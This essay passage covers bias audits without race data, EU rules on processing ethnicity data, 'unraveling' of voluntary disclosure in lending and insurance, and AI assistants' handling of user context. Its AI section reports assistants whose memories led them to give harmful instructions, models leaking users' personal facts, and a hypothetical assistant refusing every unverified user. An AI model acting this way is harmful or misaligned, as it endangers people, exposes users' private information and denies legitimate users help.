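*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) reports that BISG's probabilities are generally accurate, but that an auditor who relies on them can still badly misjudge the size of a disparity. In the loan example, the lender refuses 48% of group B and 32% of group A, a gap of 16 points. Suppose names and addresses sort the applicants into two sets of 500, one containing 400 members of group B and the other 100. An analyst correctly gives each person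 in the mostly-B set an 80% chance of belonging to group B, and each person in the mostly-A set 20%.

If names and addresses make no difference to the lender's decisions within each group, the lender refuses 224 people in the mostly-B set and 176 in the mostly-A set. The standard method counts each refusal in the mostly-B set as 0.8 of a refusal for group B and 0.2 for group A, and does the reverse in the other set. This gives estimated refusal rates of 42.9% for group B and 37.1% for group A. The estimated gap is less than 6 points, when the true gap is 16, even though every probability was correct.

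The method errs because it divides refusals between the groups as if ethnicity made no difference among people with similar names and addresses, when the lender actually refused a larger share of group B within each set of such people. The method would have given correct results if the lender had looked only at names and addresses.

McCartan and colleagues measured the error with North Carolina's voter records, in which people state their own race. Black and White voters' rates of registration as Democrats differed by 54.6 percentage points. The most popular BISG method gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and their own method gave 48.5. Their method assumes that surnames make no difference to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. This is usually more plausible than the popular method's assumption, but it fails if an employer rejects people because of how their surnames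 sound. An auditor therefore has to know something about how discrimination happens before choosing a way to measure it.

BISG also reportedly works less well for younger people, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which describes its use at LinkedIn. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) notes that the usual margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the race estimates, so results look more precise than they are.

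Inference is still better than nothing when an audit finds a gap. McCartan and colleagues applied their method to tax data and found that Black and Hispanic taxpayers claim the mortgage interest deduction much less often than White and Asian taxpayers, and that differences in home ownership don't fully explain the gap. Since the standard method tends to understate disparities, a large measured gap is worth taking seriously, but the true gap may be large even when the measured one is small.

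### What European law allows

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. The special categories listed in the notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* include ethnic origin but not sex or age. A European lender can therefore compare its treatment of men and women without an exception, but needs one to compare its treatment of ethnic groups.

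Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk under the Act. But a provider is an organisation that develops a system or has it developed, so Article 10(5) did not cover a bank that bought its scoring system from another company.

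That has changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, deleted Article 10(5) and replaced it with a new Article 4a. The regulation is law: Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator. Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It also sets conditions:

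- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, for instance by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality;
- no other party receives or can access the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
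- its records explain why it needed the data.

A recital ties this permission to Article 9 by declaring that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest. The text also keeps the word "strictly". SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the national governments reinstated this standard during the negotiations. The National Law Review reports that Europe's data protection authorities had asked for it in January 2026.

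Article 4a does not let a lender use ethnicity to decide who gets a loan, though the "correction" it permits may come close. A lender that reweighted its training data, as Amsterdam's developers did, would use ethnicity to build the model but not to score anyone. Article 4a does not require applicants to disclose their ethnicity. It also creates no general duty to look for bias, although the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to do so.

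Under the deletion rule, a lender that corrects a bias this year and updates its model next year would have to collect the data again to check the new version.

The other omnibus, which would amend the GDPR itself, is not yet law. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that under the Council's text, special category data may be present in AI training data only incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's output and away from third parties. Because an auditor has to collect data on ethnicity deliberately, this provision would hardly help.

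### The case against collecting

Andrus and Villeneuve think researchers underrate the risks of collecting demographic data, though they do not say that organisations should never collect it. The most obvious risk is misuse. A lender that records its applicants' ethnicity to test for bias could use the data to discriminate instead. The data could also leak, or a later government could demand it.

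A second danger is misclassification. A form that offers six ethnic groups forces some people into a category they would not choose, and inferring their ethnicity does the same without their knowledge. Self-reported answers are the most accurate, but many people leave the question blank. Labeling people from photographs avoids blanks but cannot identify a trait such as sexuality. An audit can also miss discrimination that affects only part of a category. If the lender treated Korean applicants well and Indian applicants badly, the average for "Asian" might look normal.

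Collecting this data may also widen surveillance, as Cooper and Abrams argued about asking extra questions of groups that institutions already watch closely. Fear of how the data will be used can also discourage people from taking part. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which the US Census Bureau called a proposed citizenship question a "major barrier" to participation, because people feared retaliation against particular ethnic groups.

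Andrus and Villeneuve also object that measurement lets the organisation define what counts as bias. The lender could choose Hinsch's test, which it passes, while a tenants' association would probably compare the good payers the lender refused. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders choose the test but a weak one against collecting the data, because nobody can run either comparison without it.

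Missing data also harms people. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that many American states and localities left race out of their Covid-19 records. This hid how badly the disease was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities until the data improved.

### Keeping the audit away from the decision

The simplest safeguard is to store demographic data separately. Gupta and colleagues propose that only the office that measures disparities should see this data, and that a separate office should handle claims. For example, the Treasury's tax analysts could use Census data on race while the IRS staff who choose whom to audit could not. This protects people from the officials who decide their cases, but the organisation still holds both sets of records, so a hacker, a court order or a new head of department could bring them together.

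A trusted third party offers more protection against the organisation itself. IAPP's *A view from DC* suggests that an independent body might test for bias and act as a data intermediary. Applicants would tell this body their ethnicity, the lender would send it the decisions, and it would report back only each group's refusal rate, so the lender would never see anyone's answer. But the intermediary would hold both the ethnicity data and the decisions, and if it served many lenders, its database would be attractive to attackers.

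European law makes it hard for an intermediary to obtain this data. A lender that collects ethnicity under Article 4a may not pass it to another party. The intermediary could collect the answers itself, but it would probably need each person's explicit consent because it would be neither the provider nor the user of the lender's system. The Council's text for the GDPR omnibus might eventually help. According to KIberblick, coded data would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind the codes.

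With encrypted computation, no single party needs to hold the answers. In one version, each applicant writes 1 for group B or 0 for group A, then splits that figure into two numbers whose sum, when divided by 1,000, leaves the figure as the remainder. A member of group B might send 731 to the lender and 270 to an auditor, since 731 + 270 = 1,001. Each number is random on its own, so neither the lender nor the auditor can learn the applicant's group from the number it receives. The lender then lists the 400 people it refused, and each party adds up its numbers for those people. The sum of the two totals, divided by 1,000, leaves a remainder of 240, the number of refused applicants in group B.

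This protects individual answers if either the lender or the auditor leaks its data, but not if the two collude, because they could combine their numbers for one person. The totals can also reveal individual answers. If the lender asked for the total for all 400 refused applicants and then for 399 of them, the difference would reveal the missing person's ethnicity. The auditor could prevent this by adding a little random noise to each total. Noise of about ten people either way would barely affect a count of 240 but would badly distort a count of 12, so the audit would be least reliable for the smallest groups. Gupta and colleagues consider such techniques important but unlikely to be a complete solution.

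A lender can also limit the harm by applying data minimization to the audit itself and surveying fewer people. If it had 100,000 applicants and surveyed 2,000, half from each group, it could measure a 16-point gap in refusal rates to within about four points either way, and the other 98,000 would disclose nothing. But if the sample were random and a group made up only 2% of it, the lender would have 40 answers from that group, and its estimate of the group's refusal rate could be off by 15 points.

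None of these methods can make people answer. If half of the refused applicants in group B left the question blank and everyone else answered, group B's refusal rate would appear to be about 32%, the same as group A's. The lender would see that refused applicants had answered less often, but not which group those who hadn't answered belonged to.

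## Can people choose what to reveal?

One proposal is to let each person choose how much a system should know about them. People who want to explain themselves would do so, and everyone else would keep their privacy. Whether this works depends on how the organisation treats people who say nothing. A loan applicant may hurt her application if she skips a question that the lender uses to decide. Skipping an auditor's question about ethnicity does not affect her application, though it makes the audit less reliable.

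### How silence becomes expensive

Suppose the lender stops asking the 400 applicants without clean rent records about hospital stays, and instead invites them to send a hospital letter. The 100 who have been in hospital all send one, which lowers their estimated risk to 10%. The lender can work out that the other 300 were not in hospital, so it estimates their risk at 53.3% instead of 42.5%. It has learned as much about them as if they had answered the question.

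This lender would have refused the 300 anyway, because its cutoff is 15%. Applicants who stay silent lose more with a lender that accepts risky borrowers and charges them for the risk. Suppose a second lender accepts all 400, loses €200 on each default, and charges just enough to cover its expected losses. If it cannot tell the 400 apart, it charges each of them €148. Once the letters arrive, it charges the 100 who sent them €22 each and the 300 who stayed silent €229 each.

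Some of the 300 can also prove they have savings. Suppose 100 have large savings and a 30% risk, 100 have small savings and a 50% risk, and 100 have no savings and an 80% risk.

| Who has sent proof | Risk of those still silent | Charge to those still silent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42.5% | €148 |
| People with a hospital stay | 53.3% | €229 |
| Also people with large savings | 65% | €371 |
| Also people with small savings | 80% | €800 |

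People with large savings gain from proving them at any stage, because they then pay €86. People with small savings would pay €200 if they proved them. At the start they do better by staying silent and paying €148, but once everyone with better evidence has sent it, they would pay €371 by staying silent, so they send proof too. The last 100 people can't choose what to reveal, because only people without savings are still silent.

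Economists call this process unraveling. Disclosure remains voluntary in name but becomes compulsory in effect, because the lender treats silence as bad news.

The law professor Scott Peppet argued in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011) that cheap digital records would spread unraveling through the economy. Companies had long sorted people using whatever data they could gather, but now they could also reward people for sending in verified records. One insurer gave drivers up to 25% off if a monitor in the car showed they drove safely, and Peppet expected that refusing the monitor might one day amount to admitting bad driving. A company installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, was counting on a similar effect, and one of its executives said that opting out "puts more of a flag on you" than taking part.

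Even when people control their data, a company can press them to release it. People can also feel pressure to disclose information without being asked. A student told Peppet that another woman was telling employers at interviews that she did not want children in the next five years. The student felt she had to say something similar, or employers would assume she did want them.

Peppet acknowledges that disclosure has benefits. Catherine Taylor, whom a background-check company confused with another woman, would have gained from a verified record of her own. He also concedes that a bad driver has no obvious right to have safe drivers subsidise her premium. But he worries that each small disclosure may look worthwhile even if all of them together leave people with nothing they can keep private.

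### What stops the process

Unraveling requires proof that is cheap and easy to get. In the loan example, a hospital letter saves its sender €126 at first, so nobody would send one if the fees and trouble of getting it outweighed that saving. Peppet cites a study of eBay's car auctions, where sellers readily posted photographs, which were cheap and easy for the buyer to check, but disclosed less when disclosure cost more.

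It also slows down when people might have innocent reasons for staying silent. If 40 of the 100 hospital patients had lost their papers or did not know that a letter would help, the silent group would number 340 and have a risk of 48.2%, and their charge would be €186 instead of €229. Peppet doubts that this protects individuals much, since an insurer knows that its customers know how fast they drive.

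The other side also has to notice the silence and draw the right conclusion. Before US law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressing printed the fat content and makers of fattier dressings often did not, so shoppers could not tell a moderately fatty dressing from a very fatty one. Lenders and insurers are much better than shoppers at interpreting silence, so individuals can expect it to protect them less than it protects companies.

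Social norms can also discourage people from revealing information. Peppet describes a study in which Black and female college applicants were more likely than others to withhold reasonably good test scores, perhaps because many considered the test unfair. Judging by the Dartmouth figures, a disadvantaged student can miss out on a place by withholding a high score.

Peppet compares three kinds of legal rule. A ban on asking for information does little, because people volunteer facts that favour them. A ban on disclosing it can work for banks, which are not allowed to publicise their examiners' reports, but forbidding people to describe themselves on a résumé would be strange and, in the United States, unconstitutional. He thinks a ban on using the information is the most likely to work. His examples include the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), which covers health insurers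 as well as employers.

In the loan example, a ban on using hospital stays would return all 400 borrowers to a charge of €148, including the 100 with a good excuse. A narrower rule could forbid the lender only from penalizing borrowers for silence, much as American judges tell juries not to hold a defendant's silence against him. The 100 would then pay €22 and the other 300 would still pay €148, but the lender would fall about €11,300 short of covering its losses. If it also lent to the 600 people with clean records, it could make up the difference by charging an extra €20 to each of the 570 who repay.

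Rules that protect the right to stay silent therefore leave someone worse off. Peppet expects people with good records to resist such rules, which would turn a dispute between consumers and companies into one among consumers.

### Drivers who let their insurer watch

Car insurance is a good test of Peppet's prediction. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a major US insurer that invited new customers to plug a tracking device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, speed, night driving and hard braking. Customers got a discount averaging 4.6% for joining, and later a discount or surcharge based on how they drove. The data covers more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

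Only about 10–20% of customers completed the monitoring. Jin and Vasserman compared the change in these drivers' claims with the change among unmonitored drivers, and estimated that the monitored drivers made about 30% fewer claims while the device was in the car than they did afterwards. Safer driving under observation explained 64% of the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers. The rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer.

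The monitoring also gave the insurer lasting information about each driver's risk. In the six months after it ended, drivers who had completed it were 22% safer than those who had declined. The best-scoring fifth were 60% safer than the decliners, and the worst-scoring fifth were 40% riskier. At renewal, monitored drivers received an extra discount of 7% on average.

The insurer kept the same base price for people who declined monitoring, partly because so few customers took part. If 15% of customers are monitored and are 22% safer than the rest, the remaining 85% are only about 3% riskier than the average customer. A 3% surcharge would persuade hardly anyone to accept a tracker, and a larger one would drive customers to competitors. In Jin and Vasserman's model, a large surcharge would not have been profitable.

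They also estimate that the average driver would need to gain $93 to accept monitoring. This figure, which was lower for safer drivers, includes the effort of driving carefully and making another decision, as well as the loss of privacy. Because many people disliked being tracked, they had reasons to refuse other than bad driving, and this protected those who declined.

The program also let people back out. Of those who started, 27% did not finish, and nearly all of them left during a two-month grace period, when the insurer told them what discount to expect and leaving carried no penalty. An insurer could easily have treated leaving after a poor forecast as a sign of risk, so the lack of a penalty depended on how the insurer chose to set prices.

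The program produced a gain of about $13 per driver per year, after subtracting competing insurers' losses. The insurer kept its scores private, so a safe driver could not easily take hers to a competitor. Jin and Vasserman considered a rule requiring the insurer to share its scores. The rule would lower prices for monitored drivers, but it would also give the insurer less reason to pay people to join. *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the harm from this weaker incentive would outweigh the benefit to consumers.

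These results are the best available evidence that voluntary disclosure can leave people who decline unharmed, but they come from an early stage of monitoring. No competitor offered it in the three states used for the pricing model until the second half of 2016. If half of all drivers accepted and the 22% difference persisted, those who declined would be about 12% riskier than average, and an insurer would have much more reason to charge them more. According to Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, many American insurers now push customers to sign up, offering some drivers discounts of up to 30 or 40% and others none.

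### Driving data sold without consent

A driver can refuse her insurer's tracker and still be tracked by her car. From 2016 to 2024, General Motors (GM) ran a program called Smart Driver, which recorded how its customers drove. State attorneys general alleged that GM sold this information to data brokers without consent, and that the brokers sold it to insurers. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that nearly 10.3 million drivers were affected.

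GM agreed in October 2026 to pay $220 million to settle claims by 36 attorneys general, and it must now get express consent before collecting or disclosing driving and location data. Some insurers had used the data to help set customers' rates, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*. The US Federal Trade Commission had already finalised an order restricting what GM may share with consumer reporting agencies.

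According to Smalley (2026), in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*, most people in GM's program enrolled at a dealership while buying a car, and dealers allegedly paid employees a bonus for each enrolment. GM also allegedly told more than 370,000 customers that it was not monitoring them when it was. It later removed them from the program without telling them, but brokers and insurers kept the data it had already sold. A similar lawsuit by Texas was still open at the time of the settlement.

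The penalty is about $21 per driver, less than a quarter of the $93 that the average driver in Jin and Vasserman's study would have wanted for agreeing to be monitored, although that program also asked people to drive more carefully. It is still far more than GM earned per driver. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) estimates that GM made about $20 million nationwide from its sales to two brokers.

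California reached its own settlement with GM in May 2026, for $12.75 million. It was the state attorney general's first case enforcing data minimization. GM had kept driving data long after it was needed for roadside assistance, and then sold it. But the sales did not raise Californians' premiums, probably because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. Drivers in other states had no such protection. This supports Peppet's preference for rules about use, since California's rule probably protected drivers even though GM ignored the rules about consent.

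### What an assistant knows about its user

AI assistants have to respond to people they may have no information about. Suppose two users ask whether to quit a stressful job tomorrow. One has savings and a new job offer, while the other is in debt and has recently been suicidal. A cheerful answer would not harm the first user but could be dangerous for the second.

*PSG-Agent* (2025) cites two studies which found that whether an answer is safe depends on the user's circumstances and state of mind. In one, *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave six language models 14,000 scenarios from seven sensitive areas of life, with and without background information about the user. The background information raised the models' safety scores by 43.2% on average. Some facts helped much more than others, so the researchers built a system that chooses which facts to ask each user for.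 It asked only 2.7 questions per user on average and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%.

These tests supplied true facts, but real users may lie, and a person in crisis may not mention the one fact that matters. *PSG-Agent* proposes a safeguard that adjusts its safety rules to a profile of the user and looks for signs of risk across conversations, so it would not rely on the user to speak up. But such a system has to profile every user to protect the few at risk.

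More context can also make answers less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes a test in which assistants with and without memories of the user received the same harmful requests. Innocent memories led some assistants to answer requests that an assistant without memory refused. One assistant that remembered a user's hiking trips treated a harmful request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions, although the user had not offered hiking as a reason for asking. The assistant gave an irrelevant fact too much weight, as the interviewers in the grade-prediction experiment did with their impressions of other students.

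Users can volunteer context themselves, but at present anyone can claim to be a nurse, so the claim is weak evidence and its absence is even weaker. Unraveling could begin if assistants accepted verified credentials. Suppose 10,000 people ask how much of a common medicine is dangerous, and 100 of them intend harm. An assistant that answers whenever the risk is below 2% would answer them all, because the risk is 1%. Now suppose 6,000 health workers verify their jobs, and 10 of these intend harm. Among the remaining 4,000 people, 90 intend harm, a risk of 2.25%, so the assistant would refuse them all, including worried parents and novelists who have no credential to show, even though nothing about them has changed.

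Users who do share their context also need the assistant to disclose it only where appropriate. In *CIMemories* (2025), Mireshghallah and colleagues invented users with more than 100 personal facts each, and had language models write messages on their behalf. Each fact was appropriate for some tasks and inappropriate for others. For example, a user's illness belongs in a message to her doctor, but not in one to her landlord. The worst model disclosed up to 69% of the facts inappropriately. GPT-5's rate was much lower, but it rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Models that disclosed less were often less useful, because they also left out facts that the task needed.

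Newer models have replaced the ones in this study and may be better at withholding personal information. But accumulating errors are a problem for any assistant with a long memory, because users cannot foresee every later task in which something they told it once might come up.

### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, and the user's stated age. Users it places under 18, or whose age it cannot estimate with confidence, get stricter limits on graphic violence and on sexual or violent role play. Adults who are wrongly restricted can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

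Like a credit score, an age estimate compares a person with others who behave similarly. An adult who asks for help with algebra every evening may be classified as a teenager, even if she is a teacher or is studying for a qualification she missed at school.

A more cautious system makes more adults prove their age. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18. The error rates below are invented.

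| Rule | Minors who get the adult version | Adults who must prove their age |
|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone for proof | 0, if the proof is reliable | 900,000 |
| Cautious: catches 97% of minors, misjudges 15% of adults | 3,000 | 135,000 |
| Less cautious: catches 90% of minors, misjudges 5% of adults | 10,000 | 45,000 |

With either version of prediction, the service asks far fewer adults for proof than it would with a universal check, but it analyses the behaviour of all one million users. With the cautious setting, it catches 7,000 more minors than with the other but asks 90,000 more adults for proof, about 13 for each extra minor.

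Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can decline to prove their age, but as more of them send proof, those who don't are increasingly likely to be minors. On the less cautious setting, the system classifies 135,000 people as under 18, and a third of them are adults. If 40,000 of those adults send selfies, only 5,000 adults remain among the other 95,000 people, so anyone who has not sent proof is almost certainly a minor. An adult who doesn't send a selfie loses little here because she still gets the restricted version, but she would lose much more if a service locked her out.

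People who send proof also risk having it exposed. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor used the photographs to review age appeals, so the people at risk included adults who only wanted to correct a mistake about their age.

A better form of proof would reveal only that the holder is over 18. In July 2025 the European Commission released a prototype app designed to do this without disclosing a name or date of birth. It would have protected Discord's users. But such an app also removes one of the obstacles to unraveling, because it makes proof easy and safe. Few websites would ask visitors for a passport to read an article, but many might ask for a yes-or-no proof of age, which seems harmless, and treat anyone who refused as a child.

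### Following the people who decline

To find out whether voluntary disclosure can work, researchers need to follow the people who stay silent. A lender that charges borrowers according to risk could randomly give applicants one of three forms. The first would not invite a written explanation. The second would invite one, and the lender could draw conclusions from silence. The third would also invite one, but the lender would have to charge silent applicants as if they had received the first form.

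The lender would then compare, across the three forms, what it charged silent applicants who later repaid. If they paid about the same with all three, people could safely choose what to reveal. If they paid more only when the lender could use their silence, the choice would need legal protection, and the trial would show how much that protection would cost other borrowers. Researchers should also ask a sample of silent applicants why they did not write. If most valued their privacy or could not get the papers, their silence would be weak evidence of whether they would repay.

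Insurance regulators could track the base price that unmonitored drivers pay as monitoring spreads, with California as a comparison. For AI assistants, researchers could send the same innocent requests from new accounts before and after a service introduces verified credentials, and count the refusals. These studies would have to run until a large share of people had chosen to disclose, because take-up of 10–20%, as in Jin and Vasserman's data, puts little pressure on everyone else to do the same.
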